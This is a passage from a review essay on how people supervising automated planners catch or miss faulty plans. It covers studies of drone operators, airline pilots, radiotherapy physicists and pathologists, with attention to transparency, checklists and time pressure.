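It makes sense to be less suspicious of plans that are usually right, but the rare mistakes in high-confidence plans are then the most likely to get through. Tatasciore and colleagues had hoped that the lower confidence label would prompt students to study the graphs more closely and catch more mistakes. They found no sign of this, and students with the labels did no better overall than students without them.

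### More discerning, or more willing to agree?

With the graphs, the students became better at telling faulty plans from sound ones (d' rose) but also more reluctant to reject a plan (c rose). These changes had opposite effects on how often the students caught faulty plans, so the detection rate barely changed. The signal-detection formulas imply that it would have risen by about five percentage points if the students had not become more reluctant to reject plans.

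Tatasciore and colleagues describe the same pattern in two earlier experiments by members of their group. When transparency was high, students were better at telling good advice from bad, but mainly they accepted more good advice, and they became more inclined to agree. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and others, however, people given more transparency rejected fewer wrong recommendations and became less able to tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

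The one partial exception is a 2023 experiment by Gegoff and others, in which participants learned before each set of missions how reliable the automation was. Greater transparency helped them reject more of the wrong advice when the automation was less reliable, but not when it was more reliable. The researchers suggested that people who expected good advice may not have examined the extra information closely.

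*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) looked more directly at whether people checked the machine's advice. Participants also chose vehicles for missions with the help of a fallible decision aid. They could check its advice with a calculator, but checking incurred a small financial penalty. Some decisions carried more financial risk than others.

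When more money was at risk, participants used the calculator more often and rejected more of the wrong advice. Greater transparency made them use the calculator less and stop taking extra time over high-risk decisions, and their decisions were no more accurate.

Loft and colleagues count the drop in checking as a benefit, because people reached equally good decisions with less effort. That is fair if participants used the display to check the advice. But the display came from the same decision aid as the advice, whereas the calculator let people work out the answer themselves. An operator who finds the machine's account of its reasoning sensible may feel they have already checked the advice. In a system where mistakes are rarer or harder to see, giving up the independent check could do more harm than it did here.

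Transparency seems to have helped most in the base-defence experiments, perhaps partly because of the kind of mistake the agent made. In those experiments, the operator had information that the agent lacked, so seeing the agent's assumptions could reveal a conflict. The Recommender, by contrast, had the same information as the student but used it wrongly. To catch its mistake, the student had to compare the graphs with the map item by item, which is much closer to redoing the calculation. The experiments also differ in other ways, and none tested this explanation.

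### Approving a strike or stopping one

In all these experiments, the person had to make a choice for each mission. Under management by exception, the machine instead goes ahead unless the operator stops it, and a missed mistake can be deadly. The US Army has often run its Patriot air-defence missiles this way. During the Iraq war, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people.

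Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied this arrangement in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, and cite the Patriot case as an example of the danger. They asked 12 people to supervise four drones in a simulated bombing mission, with 30 minutes to destroy 19 targets. Nine were Air Force officers or members of the officer training corps. None had operated a military drone, but they trained for at least an hour and a half before the test.

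Each participant used one of four versions of the software, so there were only three people per version:

- The manual version listed the targets and their deadlines in a table, and the operator armed and fired the weapons.
- The passive version showed the same information on a timeline.
- The active version also marked busy periods ahead on the timeline and recommended changes to relieve them.
- The "super active" version, which used management by exception, armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the operator stopped it within 30 seconds.

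The plans were simple schedules that were valid at the start but became faulty when circumstances changed. In particular, headquarters sometimes removed a target from the orders during the mission and alerted the operator with a red message and a sound. If a drone still struck that target, the researchers called it a critical error.

Under management by exception, the drones spent the least time waiting for attention or doing the wrong thing. In the busier of two sessions, operators using it scored higher than those with the active version, but not significantly higher than those with the manual or passive versions.

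The researchers also report that management by exception led to more strikes on friendly targets (targets that headquarters had removed), but the evidence is very thin. The 12 operators made eight such strikes in total, one in the quieter session and seven in the busier one. The manual and exception versions both had more than the other two, but the difference between versions was not statistically significant (p = 0.88). The pace of events had a clearer effect (p = 0.03). In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2013) later studied how often automation should propose new plans.

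Mitchell and colleagues classify all eight strikes as errors of commission, meaning that the operator took a wrong action. That description fits the manual version, where the operator had to arm and fire the weapon, but under management by exception a wrong strike went ahead if the operator did nothing. The researchers suggest that these operators had become complacent about firing because they saw it as the computer's job. Yet the same operators readily changed the drones' routes and often cancelled strikes correctly. In eight of 13 correct cancellations, they removed the target from the plan instead of using the button for stopping the strike.

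The experiment can't show whether management by consent is safer than management by exception, because it had no version in which the computer proposed a strike and waited for approval. The researchers considered that level of automation similar to management by exception, so they left it out. But the difference matters a great deal for catching mistakes, because a computer that needs approval won't fire if the operator misses the message from headquarters.

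Mitchell and colleagues cite a direct comparison from 2002, in which Ruff, Narayanan and Draper found that people supervising several simulated drones performed better under management by consent than under manual control or management by exception. In the MIT experiment, the active version was the closest match to management by consent, and it did worst in the busy session.

The active version drew operators' attention to trouble many minutes ahead, and they tried to rearrange the whole schedule to avoid it. They kept asking headquarters for later deadlines, often without considering how a delay would affect the next targets, while more urgent tasks built up. Many operators with either timeline also stopped looking at the map, and some sent their drones straight through areas where the enemy could hit them. Operators with the manual version kept checking both screens because they had to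 compare the deadlines in their table with the clock on the map display.

### What operators know when the agent does the planning

In the MIT experiment, operators under management by exception seemed to understand the current situation better than the others, although people who supervise an automated system are often thought to lose track of what it is doing. The researchers attribute this to the computer taking over the firing, which left operators more time to watch the screens.

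Some of this result may come from how the researchers measured awareness. They rated each operator partly by how long drones sat idle at their targets because nobody had noticed them. When the computer fires on time, drones sit idle for less time, so the operator's rating improves even if the operator pays no more attention. The researchers also asked factual questions during the missions, but they dropped the answers from the analysis because the answers did not agree with the ratings.

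Roth and Schulte (2022) used a more direct test, and their results suggested the opposite. In *Experimental Evaluation of Mission-Planning Support in Multi-User Manned-Unmanned Teaming Applications*, ten military helicopter pilots, who averaged nearly 2,500 flight hours, managed three drones from a helicopter simulator. During each mission, other units asked to borrow a drone, and the pilot had to fit the request into the existing plan.

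In some missions the pilots did this by hand. In others, a planning agent either showed them a range of workable solutions without ranking them or proposed the one it rated best. The pilots could accept the proposal at once or change which drone took the job and when. The researchers stopped the simulation once in each mission, without warning, and asked the pilots to mark the drones' positions on an empty map.

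| | By hand | Range of solutions | Single proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average response time | 25.2 seconds | 17.9 seconds | 16.7 seconds |
| Error in the drones' positions | 1.91 | 1.86 | 2.39 |
| Workload, from 0 to 6 | 2.05 | 2.30 | 1.80 |

The pilots responded fastest and found the work easiest when they were given a single proposal, but their error in locating the drones was about 25% larger than when they planned by hand. They also marked larger areas where the drones might be, so they seem to have known they were less sure. Roth and Schulte suggest that people remember a plan, and the reasons for it, because they worked it out or chose it themselves.

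None of these differences was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with only ten pilots. The pattern does fit the experiment by Friesen and colleagues, in which helicopter pilots overlooked better routes when the display gave them one finished answer but not when it showed many possibilities. In Roth and Schulte's study, pilots chose from a range of solutions almost as fast as they judged a single proposal, and they still knew where their drones were.

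Roth and Schulte report no faulty proposals, so their results concern what pilots would need to know to catch a mistake, not how often they would do so. For instance, a pilot who has lost track of a drone would struggle to notice that a plan sends it to a job it cannot reach in time.

### How far the laboratory rates apply to real operations

The 72% detection rate comes from students with an average age of 20, who took part in a two-hour session for course credit and a bonus of up to 30 Australian dollars. Tatasciore and colleagues note that trained operators probably have different skills and motivation, and that real supervision involves more information and several tasks at once. They add that studies of experts in more realistic settings, including soldiers, ship navigators and nuclear plant operators, have generally found that transparency improves performance. But their own results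 show that performance can improve without people catching more mistakes.

Several features of the experiment probably made the students more alert to mistakes than operators would be at work. A quarter of the plans were faulty, and an organisation would be unlikely to keep using a planner that was wrong that often. The students also knew from their training that the Recommender was "only reasonably reliable", and they found out after every mission whether it had been right. An operator may wait a long time to learn that a plan was poor, or never find out.

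Low stakes probably had the opposite effect. Loft and colleagues' participants caught more wrong advice when they stood to lose more money, so operators with lives at stake might well check more carefully than students do. But checking took effort. Participants reported a higher workload for the high-risk decisions, and they had only one mission to think about at a time.

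## Which kinds of error do reviewers miss?

The students choosing search vehicles could find every mistake on their screens, but airline pilots often can't, because when they accept an instruction, they also approve whatever the cockpit computers will do to carry it out.

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested how well pilots notice problems when automation that follows fixed rules needs their consent. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents while responding to clearances (air traffic control instructions, such as a new altitude or runway). Each descent contained a different conflict that should have led the pilot to refuse or step in.

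Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, divide these conflicts into two types:

- In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong. It may break a rule or another limit on the flight, or it may be impossible, such as an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft.
- In an implementation conflict, the automation carries out the clearance badly. It may do less than the pilot expects, do more, or do the job in an unexpected way.

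The pilots often missed the conflicts and let the machine go ahead, especially when they were short of time. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss these when the automation did more than they expected.

### When the machine does more than the pilot expects

Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, describes how changing the landing runway in a Boeing 757's flight management computer deletes all the altitude limits stored for the descent. The designers assumed that a new runway often means landing in the opposite direction, which would make the old limits useless. But controllers sometimes move an aircraft to a parallel runway and expect the pilot to follow the same limits. A pilot who doesn't know about the deletion will see the new runway on the display, approve it, and later fly through an altitude limit.

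A pilot can catch a goal conflict by comparing the clearance with something already true, such as the aircraft's current altitude. Catching an implementation conflict takes more work because the pilot has to know the computer's rules, predict what it will do with the clearance, and compare that with what they want to happen.

Olson also explains why extra actions are easy to miss. Pilots of highly automated aircraft tend to look only at particular instruments, to confirm that the system is doing what they expect. Suppose a pilot approves a clearance with a new altitude and a new speed. If the computer loads only the altitude, the pilot checks the speed setting and sees that it hasn't changed. If the computer loads both but also deletes something else, both settings look right and the pilot has no reason to check further.

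Reviewers sometimes miss an error even when they look in the right place. In one simulator study that Olson describes, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers. The computer can show only a small part of its data at a time, so a pilot has to suspect a problem and then remember which page to open.

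Olson's 1999 dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, appears to cover the same experiment as the 2001 paper. It adds that pilots with high trust in air traffic control detected fewer conflicts, as did pilots with low trust in the automation. The second result is more surprising, since distrust ought to make people check. Perhaps pilots who distrust the automation use it less and are worse at predicting it.

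Pilots who had a system that loaded each clearance into the flight computers for them were less likely to notice an instruction to descend to an altitude above their own. They had lost track of their altitude, so when the aircraft unexpectedly began to climb, they were slow to respond or tried the wrong remedy, such as looking for a fault in the autopilot.

A 1992 experiment suggests the opposite. In *Experimental Studies on the Effect of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness*, Hahn and Hansman gave crews unacceptable clearances and found signs that automatic loading worked better than manual entry. The researchers thought it left crews more attention for the wider consequences of a clearance. Both results could be right, because automatic loading may help with some errors and hurt with others. Olson notes that automation can help pilots follow the overall route while making them less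 aware of details such as the current altitude.

Time pressure significantly reduced the pilots' ability to spot problems in how the automation carried out a clearance. Olson gives the example of a 1995 accident in which the crew of a Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, accepted an unexpected straight-in approach and had to reprogram the route quickly. Controllers had cleared them to fly direct to a point called Rozo. The crew entered "R", which the computer matched to a radio beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned almost all the way round. The crew took nearly a minute to realise, and the aircraft flew into rising ground.

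Expectations also affect how pilots read clearances in everyday flying. In *Flightcrew Human Factors in Message Complexity and Clearance Negotiation*, Cardosi and Lennertz (2022) analysed more than 4,000 official reports of pilots deviating from their clearances. In several cases, pilots read what they expected to see in a text message, or flew to an altitude they had requested but not received. In their own reports, pilots also described failing to notice what had changed in a revised clearance.

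The pilots in these incidents misread clearances that were correct, and incident reports can't show how often pilots read them right. But a pilot who sees the expected altitude in place of the real one would also overlook a wrong altitude.

### Which errors medical physicists catch

The figures from radiotherapy are more exact. About half of all cancer patients receive this treatment, which aims radiation at a tumour according to a plan based on a CT scan. The plan sets the target, dose and beams, and a medical physicist reviews it before treatment starts. *Early detection of potential errors during patient treatment planning* cites a 2009 estimate that there are about 270 steps between consultation and treatment, around 100 of them in planning.

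In *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans*, Gopan, Smith and colleagues (2018) put 17 errors into six mock patient charts, choosing errors that incident records suggested were both frequent and serious. Eight physicists reviewed the charts as they would real ones, with at least six physicists on each chart. Altogether, they had 113 chances to catch an error and did so 67% of the time. The table shows the errors they caught most and least often.

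| Error in the chart | Detection rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong isocentre in an X-ray-style image made from the scan | 93% | 70–99% |
| Planned dose differs from the prescribed dose | 92% | 67–99% |
| Invalid quality-assurance test | 85% | 58–96% |
| Wrong isocentre in the planning system | 38% | 18–64% |
| Wrong CT scan | 0% | 0–39% |

(The isocentre is the point in the body where the treatment beams meet.)

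The intervals are wide because each rate is based on few reviews, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table. Seriousness doesn't explain it well either, since Gopan and colleagues chose all of the errors partly because they were serious. The two isocentre errors are much the same mistake, but physicists caught one far more often than the other, depending on where the mistake appeared.

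Reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors in ordinary work. The mock charts each contained several errors, whereas a physicist may check several real plans before encountering a significant problem, according to *Simulated error training for the physics plan and chart review* (2024), a report from the American Association of Physicists in Medicine.

### What a reviewer needs to catch an error

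Researchers call the difficulty of checking a machine's answer "verification complexity." For a plan, this difficulty depends largely on where the evidence of a mistake is.

**Errors that leave a value or image visibly wrong** take the least work to find. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* (2023), Nealon, Douglas and colleagues planted errors in the Radiation Planning Assistant, a program that outlines tumours and organs on a CT scan and builds a treatment plan. The participants thought they were testing how easy the program was to use and didn't know there might be errors.

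A reviewer can notice an error and still fail to stop it. Five radiation therapists each checked 15 scans, three of which had errors. In one, the program had put the isocentre in the wrong part of the body. In another, the edge of the image cut off part of the patient. Four therapists caught all three errors. The fifth pointed out every error aloud and clearly understood the danger, but was distracted and approved the scans.

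**Two displayed items disagree.** Gopan and colleagues' physicists were good at catching mismatches between two doses, but the layout can make a comparison much harder. In the hazard tests, four trainee cancer doctors compared each patient's prescription with the request form that would go to the planning program. Two of them missed a wrong choice of lymph nodes to treat. All four complained that the form listed the choices too densely, so the researchers separated the choices by side of the body. Five new trainees then caught every error. With groups this small, the improvement could be due to chance, but it is consistent with the trainees' complaints and the trouble pilots had with cluttered pages.

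**Reviewers miss mistakes when the display leaves out the fact that would expose them.** A radiotherapy plan built on the wrong CT scan can look consistent because the target, dose and beams all fit that scan. To catch the mistake, the physicist has to know which scan the doctor meant to use. The pilots who accepted the route between two storms had a similar problem, because the program didn't account for the chance that the storms would move.

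*Combining automatic plan integrity check (APIC) with standard plan document* puts the effectiveness of a physicist's chart check at 60%, even if the physicist does it perfectly. So some errors probably leave no sign in the material physicists check.

**Reviewers can miss omissions.** Nealon and colleagues deleted ten slices from the outline of a treatment target, leaving gaps that anyone could see by scrolling through the scan. The first physicist they tested caught one of the two original errors. The researchers then fixed a software bug and restarted with the missing slices as the only error. None of the remaining physicists noticed the gaps, yet they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average.

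The physicists' comments suggest that their workflow and role also made them less likely to notice the missing slices. They had to upload files and match organ names before approving anything, and many saw approval as a step to get the plan moving. Some also said that outlining tumours wasn't their job, so they didn't feel comfortable questioning the program or the doctor. These factors would make any error harder to catch, so the test can't show how much harder omissions are to see. But omissions do pose a particular difficulty because the reviewer has to think of what should be there, as with the enemy arrangements missing from Weasel's list.

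**The plan is valid, but a better one exists.** Checking such a plan for mistakes won't reveal the better one, however thorough the reviewer is. The helicopter pilots in Friesen and colleagues' experiment had to think of another route before they could see that the proposed one was longer than necessary. The radiotherapy tests mostly leave out this kind of error, so we can learn little from their rates about how often physicists approve a safe plan when a better one was possible.

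Experts can also misjudge which errors reviewers will miss. Before the hazard tests, the researchers scored possible errors by how hard they would be to detect, with higher scores for harder ones. They gave the wrong choice of lymph nodes a 2 and the cut-off scan an 8. In the tests, half of the first group of trainees missed the wrong lymph nodes, while all five therapists noticed the cut-off scan. The scores covered the whole treatment process and not just these reviewers, so they didn't have to match the test results. Still, the mismatch is a reason to be cautious about risk scores of this kind, which several safety studies in *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, a 2023 review, rely on.

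### Human-made and machine-made plans

Gopan and colleagues took their errors from records of past incidents, not from an automated planner. In *Development and validation of a checklist* (Nealon, Court and colleagues, 2022), eight physicists reviewed plans that the Radiation Planning Assistant had made. Using their usual review methods, they caught 68% of the errors, very close to the overall rate in Gopan's study. The match could be a coincidence, since the errors and physicists were different. It gives no sign that reviewers are generally better or worse at checking machine-made plans.

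The physicists were best at catching a wrong isocentre and a wrong reference point (a marker that sets where the treatment area ends), two errors somewhat particular to this program. Nealon and colleagues attribute this to the program's report, which showed both clearly. An error from an unfamiliar machine can therefore still be easy to catch.

*A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment*, a 2019 study of the same program, found that many of the riskiest steps were the same as in manual planning, such as using the correct prescription. But the causes could differ, because an algorithm might fail at a step that a human planner would have done correctly.

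Automated planning also leaves room for human error, because someone can enter the wrong instruction and the program can follow it perfectly, producing a faulty plan. *Improving treatment plan evaluation with automation* describes a related problem with software that checks plans. In the six months after a clinic introduced such a tool in 2015, physicists found 67% fewer errors in the reference dose, but prescription errors remained frequent because staff still copied the prescription into the system by hand.

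Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, tested whether physicists could catch wrong instructions in fully automated plans. Five physicists reviewed plans for 20 prostate cancer patients. Two plans had a radiation dose of 66 gray instead of the 60 in the written standard. Four plans, including one of those two, had a safety margin of 3 millimetres all round the target instead of 4 to 6 millimetres depending on the direction. The margin allows for movement and small errors in positioning.

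The wrong doses were fairly easy to catch. Four of the five physicists caught the first and three caught the second, and nobody flagged a correct dose as wrong. (The paper gives the detection rate as 80%, although these counts come to 70%.)

The same physicists did much worse on the margins. Two of them never commented on margins and missed all four errors. The other three caught all four, but also flagged 14, 11 and 6 of the 16 correct margins. With the usual adjustment for small numbers, their d' values are about 0.2, 0.8 and 1.6, so the first could barely tell a wrong margin from a right one. Four faulty margins are too few for precise figures, but the difference from the dose errors is clear.

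The margin is harder to check than the dose, because a physicist has to measure the gap between two irregular three-dimensional shapes instead of comparing two numbers. Of the three physicists who checked the margin, two measured it by hand with a measuring tool. The third recreated it in the clinic's own planning software, but different programs draw slightly different shapes from the same instruction, so a correct margin can look wrong.

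The usual dose check wouldn't expose the mistake either, because it tests the plan against the targets the program drew, and the mistake is in those targets. The plans met their dose requirements for the program's targets but not for targets with the correct margin. For the prostate, the typical dose that reached at least 98% of the target was 59.0 gray with the program's margin and 56.2 gray with the correct one, below the required 57.

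Court and colleagues tried two aids to help physicists spot wrong margins. In half of the plans, the target's name included "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin". This made no difference, perhaps because the physicists didn't expect to find that information in a name. Later, the researchers added a reference outline 5 millimetres outside the area to be treated, which didn't help the physicists tell right margins from wrong ones either. One physicist who had ignored margins began to flag them in this last round, but only after someone had mentioned the problem.

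All five physicists worked at the same institution. The researchers deliberately didn't give them the form where staff had entered the margin, because they believed that reviewers often don't read such documents. Physicists who did read the form could compare two numbers instead of measuring shapes, so they might do much better. Court and colleagues are changing the program to fill in each clinic's standard margin and warn anyone who alters it, though they haven't yet tested whether this works.

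### What a checklist adds

Nealon and colleagues' 2022 study tested whether a checklist would help physicists review machine-made plans. Eight physicists first reviewed ten plans without one. After a two-week break, they reviewed ten more with a list of 90 items. Most complained that the list was too long, so the researchers cut it to 18 items and tested it with 14 trainee physicists, six of whom used it and eight of whom did not. Half of the plans in each set contained an error.

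| Detection rate | Without checklist | With checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Physicists, all errors | 68% (27 of 40) | 88% (35 of 40) |
| Trainees, all errors | 53% (21 of 40) | 70% (21 of 30) |
| Physicists, overall dose set too high or too low | 25% | 75% |
| Physicists, wrong target coverage | 50% | 100% |
| Trainees, wrong target coverage | 0% | 17% |

The physicists' improvement was statistically significant, but they always used the checklist second, when they already knew the program's reports better. The second test avoided this problem by randomly assigning trainees to the two groups. Its result was weaker (p = 0.08), and some trainees in the checklist group dropped out, so the rest may have been more diligent. The paper's figures are also slightly inconsistent. It says trainees without the checklist caught an average of 2.9 errors out of five, which would be 58% instead of 53% and would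 make the improvement smaller.

Nealon and colleagues don't report how often people rejected sound plans, so the checklist may have made people better at telling faulty plans from sound ones, or just more willing to find fault. Court and colleagues' results on margins show how much this difference can matter.

The errors also suited the checklist, because the researchers used the same analysis of what could go wrong with the program to write the list and to choose the errors. The test therefore measures how well a checklist works for mistakes that its writers foresaw. A checklist might be little help with mistakes caused by a planner's brittleness, unless its writers had anticipated them.

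The checklist seems most useful when the reviewer can recognise an error but might not think to look for it. Physicists know how to check the overall dose, yet without the checklist they missed three-quarters of the errors in it. Wrong target coverage was harder for the trainees. Only one of the six who had the checklist caught it, probably because it takes experience to see where one group of lymph nodes ends and another begins.

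## What does time pressure do to approval?

A checklist only helps a reviewer who has time to go through it. The pilots in Olson and Sarter's study missed more problems when they were short of time, but a deadline can lead reviewers to approve a faulty plan in several ways.

The simplest effect of time pressure is that the reviewer checks less of the plan. Someone with 20 seconds to approve a route may look at the first few legs and never reach the one that crosses a storm. In signal detection terms, the reviewer's sensitivity (d') falls.

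A deadline can also make the reviewer more willing to accept a plan on the same evidence. Sensitivity then stays the same, but response bias (c) rises.

A third possibility is that time pressure makes the machine's plan more valuable, because planning by hand takes too long. This would happen even if the reviewer checked as well as ever, since people planning without the machine would do worse. *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (Cummings, How and colleagues, 2011) describes planners that divide up tasks in seconds, where people would need minutes or hours. The planner in the study could plan ten tasks for four vehicles in less than a second. People who guided it improved the team's overall performance by up to 50%, but they made no significant difference to the parts that needed fast, precise calculation.

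It can make sense to accept a machine's plan more readily when the plan is more valuable. Let *a* be the loss from rejecting a sound plan and *b* the loss from approving a faulty one. A reviewer minimizes the average loss by rejecting a plan whenever the chance that it is faulty is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*).

A deadline can make it reasonable to approve a riskier plan, so approving more faulty plans under time pressure isn't necessarily a sign of automation bias. Suppose a reviewer loses 9 points for approving a faulty plan and only 1 point for rejecting a sound one, because there is plenty of time to make another. The reviewer should then reject any plan with more than a 10% chance of being faulty. If a deadline raises the penalty for rejecting a sound plan to 3 points, the threshold rises to 25%, and the reviewer should now approve a plan with a 20% chance of being faulty that they should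 have rejected before.

### When there is no time to plan by hand

Johnson, Kuchar and colleagues (2002), in *Interaction of automation and time pressure in a route replanning task*, studied people repairing a route under time pressure. Participants saw a route on a flat map. When the map suddenly changed, they had to move points along the route to avoid the new hazards and still reach the target on time with enough fuel.

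The automation was simple and came in four versions. One gave participants no help, and the other three suggested a route that reduced exposure to hazards, met the time and fuel limits, or did both. The researchers ran two experiments, each with four deadlines, which ranged from 20 to 55 seconds in one and from 20 to 125 seconds in the other.

The automation helped most when the deadline was shortest, and less as people had more time. This is good evidence that a machine's plan becomes more valuable under time pressure, but it doesn't show that people checked the plan any less.

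The versions that solved only part of the problem led to more routing errors than full automation or no automation, probably because a partial solution is hard to repair quickly. Suppose the suggested route avoids every hazard but takes too long. The participant has to notice the delay and then shorten the route without sending it through a hazard. Someone who starts with no suggestion, by contrast, has to keep both requirements in mind from the beginning.

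Participants were also reluctant to change the more fully automated routes, even when they could still have improved them significantly. This looks like anchoring, but people who are short of time also have a good reason to leave a workable route alone. Testing longer deadlines would help separate these explanations. The reluctance should fade if people only lacked time, but it would probably remain if they regarded the suggested route as finished.

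### Do people check less?

The clearest evidence that people check less comes from luggage screening. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) hid each X-ray image and had participants uncover it piece by piece with the mouse. This let the researchers record how much of the image each person saw before deciding. One group had 5 seconds per image and another had 10. In half of the trials, participants also had an automated aid that was right 85% of the time.

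People with 5 seconds answered faster but were worse at detecting dangerous items. They also uncovered less of the image when the bag contained nothing dangerous. We would expect a difference there, because people can stop searching once they find a weapon but must otherwise decide how much longer to look. A reviewer who has found no mistake in a plan has to make the same decision.

Participants were faster and more accurate, and needed to uncover less, when an item was where such items often appeared. If plan reviewers search the same way, those in a hurry will probably look where mistakes usually are, and a deadline will do the most harm when a mistake is somewhere unusual.

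The aid didn't make up for the lost time. It made performance worse overall, which the researchers attribute to its being only moderately reliable.

An X-ray image has no steps that depend on each other, so it is simpler to check than a plan. *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (Tatasciore and Loft, 2024) used a task closer to plan review. As in the Recommender experiment, participants accepted or rejected a machine's advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. They had either 25 or 12 seconds to decide.

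The shorter deadline made people less accurate and increased their workload. In the Recommender experiment, where the limit was 25 seconds, correct decisions took about 11 seconds on average. If these participants worked at a similar pace, a 12-second limit would have cut short many decisions they would otherwise have got right.

Showing more of the machine's reasoning made people more accurate, but it didn't reduce the harm done by the shorter deadline. Tatasciore and Loft conclude that time pressure can affect how people process the extra information. Reading an explanation and comparing it with the map also takes time. Someone who has only a few seconds may get the impression that the plan accounts for the right things without checking whether it accounts for all of them.

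These results fit the idea that people check less, but accuracy alone can't show whether the deadline made people less discerning or more willing to agree.

### Do people become readier to accept?

The best recent evidence comes from pathologists, who examine tissue for signs of disease. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) analysed the same experiment in more detail.

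The participants first made the estimates alone. At least two weeks later, they saw the same images again with estimates from a neural network that the researchers had trained to find and count tumour cells. The network was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others. In both rounds, the participants had a 10-second countdown for half of the images and no time limit for the rest.

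The researchers also measured how much weight people gave to the AI's estimate. If someone estimated 20% alone, saw an AI estimate of 40% and then answered 30%, they had moved halfway to the AI's estimate, for a weight of 0.5.

| | No time limit | 10-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, working alone | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error, with the AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
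| Average weight given to the AI's estimate | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Right judgements overturned by wrong AI estimates | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those overturned judgements | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

The AI reduced the average error by about 1.8 points without a time limit and 3.1 points with the countdown. This is consistent with the AI's advice being more valuable under time pressure, but the difference between the two reductions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.46).

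The increase in weight from 0.48 to 0.54 was statistically significant (p = 0.017), so people moved closer to the AI when they were in a hurry. But the change is small: if a person and the AI differ by 20 points, it moves the final answer by just over one point. It may also have been sensible, since participants' own estimates were worse under the countdown. The concern is that they moved towards the AI's estimate even when it was poor, though less than when it was good.

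To count serious mistakes, Rosbach and colleagues used a cut-off of 25% tumour cells, the level needed for a certain DNA test. They counted cases in which a person's answer was on the right side of the cut-off without the AI, but on the wrong side after the AI gave an answer on that side. These cases made up about 7% of all AI-assisted judgements, with or without the countdown.

That 7% is a share of all 560 judgements, not just those in which the AI was wrong. In many of them, the AI was right or the person had been wrong to begin with, so there was no right answer for the AI to overturn. The rate must have been higher among the cases where that was possible.

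The figure may also include changes the AI didn't cause. A person who estimates 24% one day might estimate 27% two weeks later without any advice. A third group that repeated the task without the AI would have shown how often this happens.

In 67 cases, people switched to the AI's answer on whether a sample had enough tumour cells for the test. They corrected a wrong answer in 29 of these cases and gave up a right one in 38. The AI improved the average estimate, but these switches did slightly more harm than good.

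In the overturned judgements, the average error was about eight points larger under the countdown, and Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe. This evidence is weak because each condition had only 19 cases and the errors varied widely. A simple t-test on the published averages, which treats the cases as independent, gives a p-value of about 0.2.

### Why the experiments disagree

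Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier research has found that time pressure can either increase or reduce people's reliance on automation. They cite a 2022 paper by Rieger and Manzey as evidence that it can reduce reliance. In the paper's two experiments, people had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to screen each luggage image. Some worked alone, while others had a decision aid with high or low reliability.

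In the first experiment, participants with the aid saw its advice before they inspected the bag. Time pressure made participants perform worse whether or not they had the aid. In the second, those with the aid inspected the bag first and then saw the advice. The shorter deadline worsened performance only among people working without the aid. The advice seems to have protected people from the effects of time pressure only when it came after their own judgement.

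That is encouraging for anyone who wants reviewers to think before they see the machine's answer. But a first look at a bag takes a few seconds, while drawing up a route or schedule may take minutes. Under a tight deadline, reviewers often have no time to make their own plan first.

| Experiment | Time limits | What people had to judge | What less time did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | 20 to 125 seconds | A route with hazards and limits on time and fuel | Made the automation more useful |
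| Rieger and colleagues | 5 or 10 seconds | An X-ray image, uncovered with a mouse | Reduced searching and detection |
| Rieger and Manzey | 4.5 or 9 seconds | An X-ray image | Harmed performance, except when advice followed the person's own inspection |
| Tatasciore and Loft | 12 or 25 seconds | A choice of vehicle for a mission | Reduced accuracy, with or without extra transparency |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 10 seconds or no limit | The percentage of tumour cells in an image | Increased the weight given to the AI's estimate |

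A time limit in seconds means little unless you know how long the task normally takes. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found that people relied on the machine more when they had less time. It also describes earlier experiments in which people compared faces without a machine's help. With no time limit, the average person took 5 or 6 seconds. In one experiment, people who saw the faces for 0.2 seconds were about 60% accurate, but those who saw them for 2 seconds did almost as well as those with no limit, at nearly 90%. In other experiments, people did worse with 2 seconds than with more time.

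The ten-second limit also restricted the pathologists less than it might seem, because they normally make this kind of estimate with a brief look. A long schedule could not be checked line by line in that time.

The effort required to check matters too. A person can form a rough overall judgement of a face or a tissue image at a glance, but may learn very little from glancing at a plan, because a mistake in one step can depend on something several steps earlier.

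Following an aid more often can look good or bad depending on how often the aid is wrong. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes work by Rice and Keller (2009), who found that time pressure could improve results when people had a highly reliable aid. With plenty of time, people tended to ignore the aid's recommendations and did worse than it would have done alone. Under time pressure, they followed it more and did as well as the aid or better.

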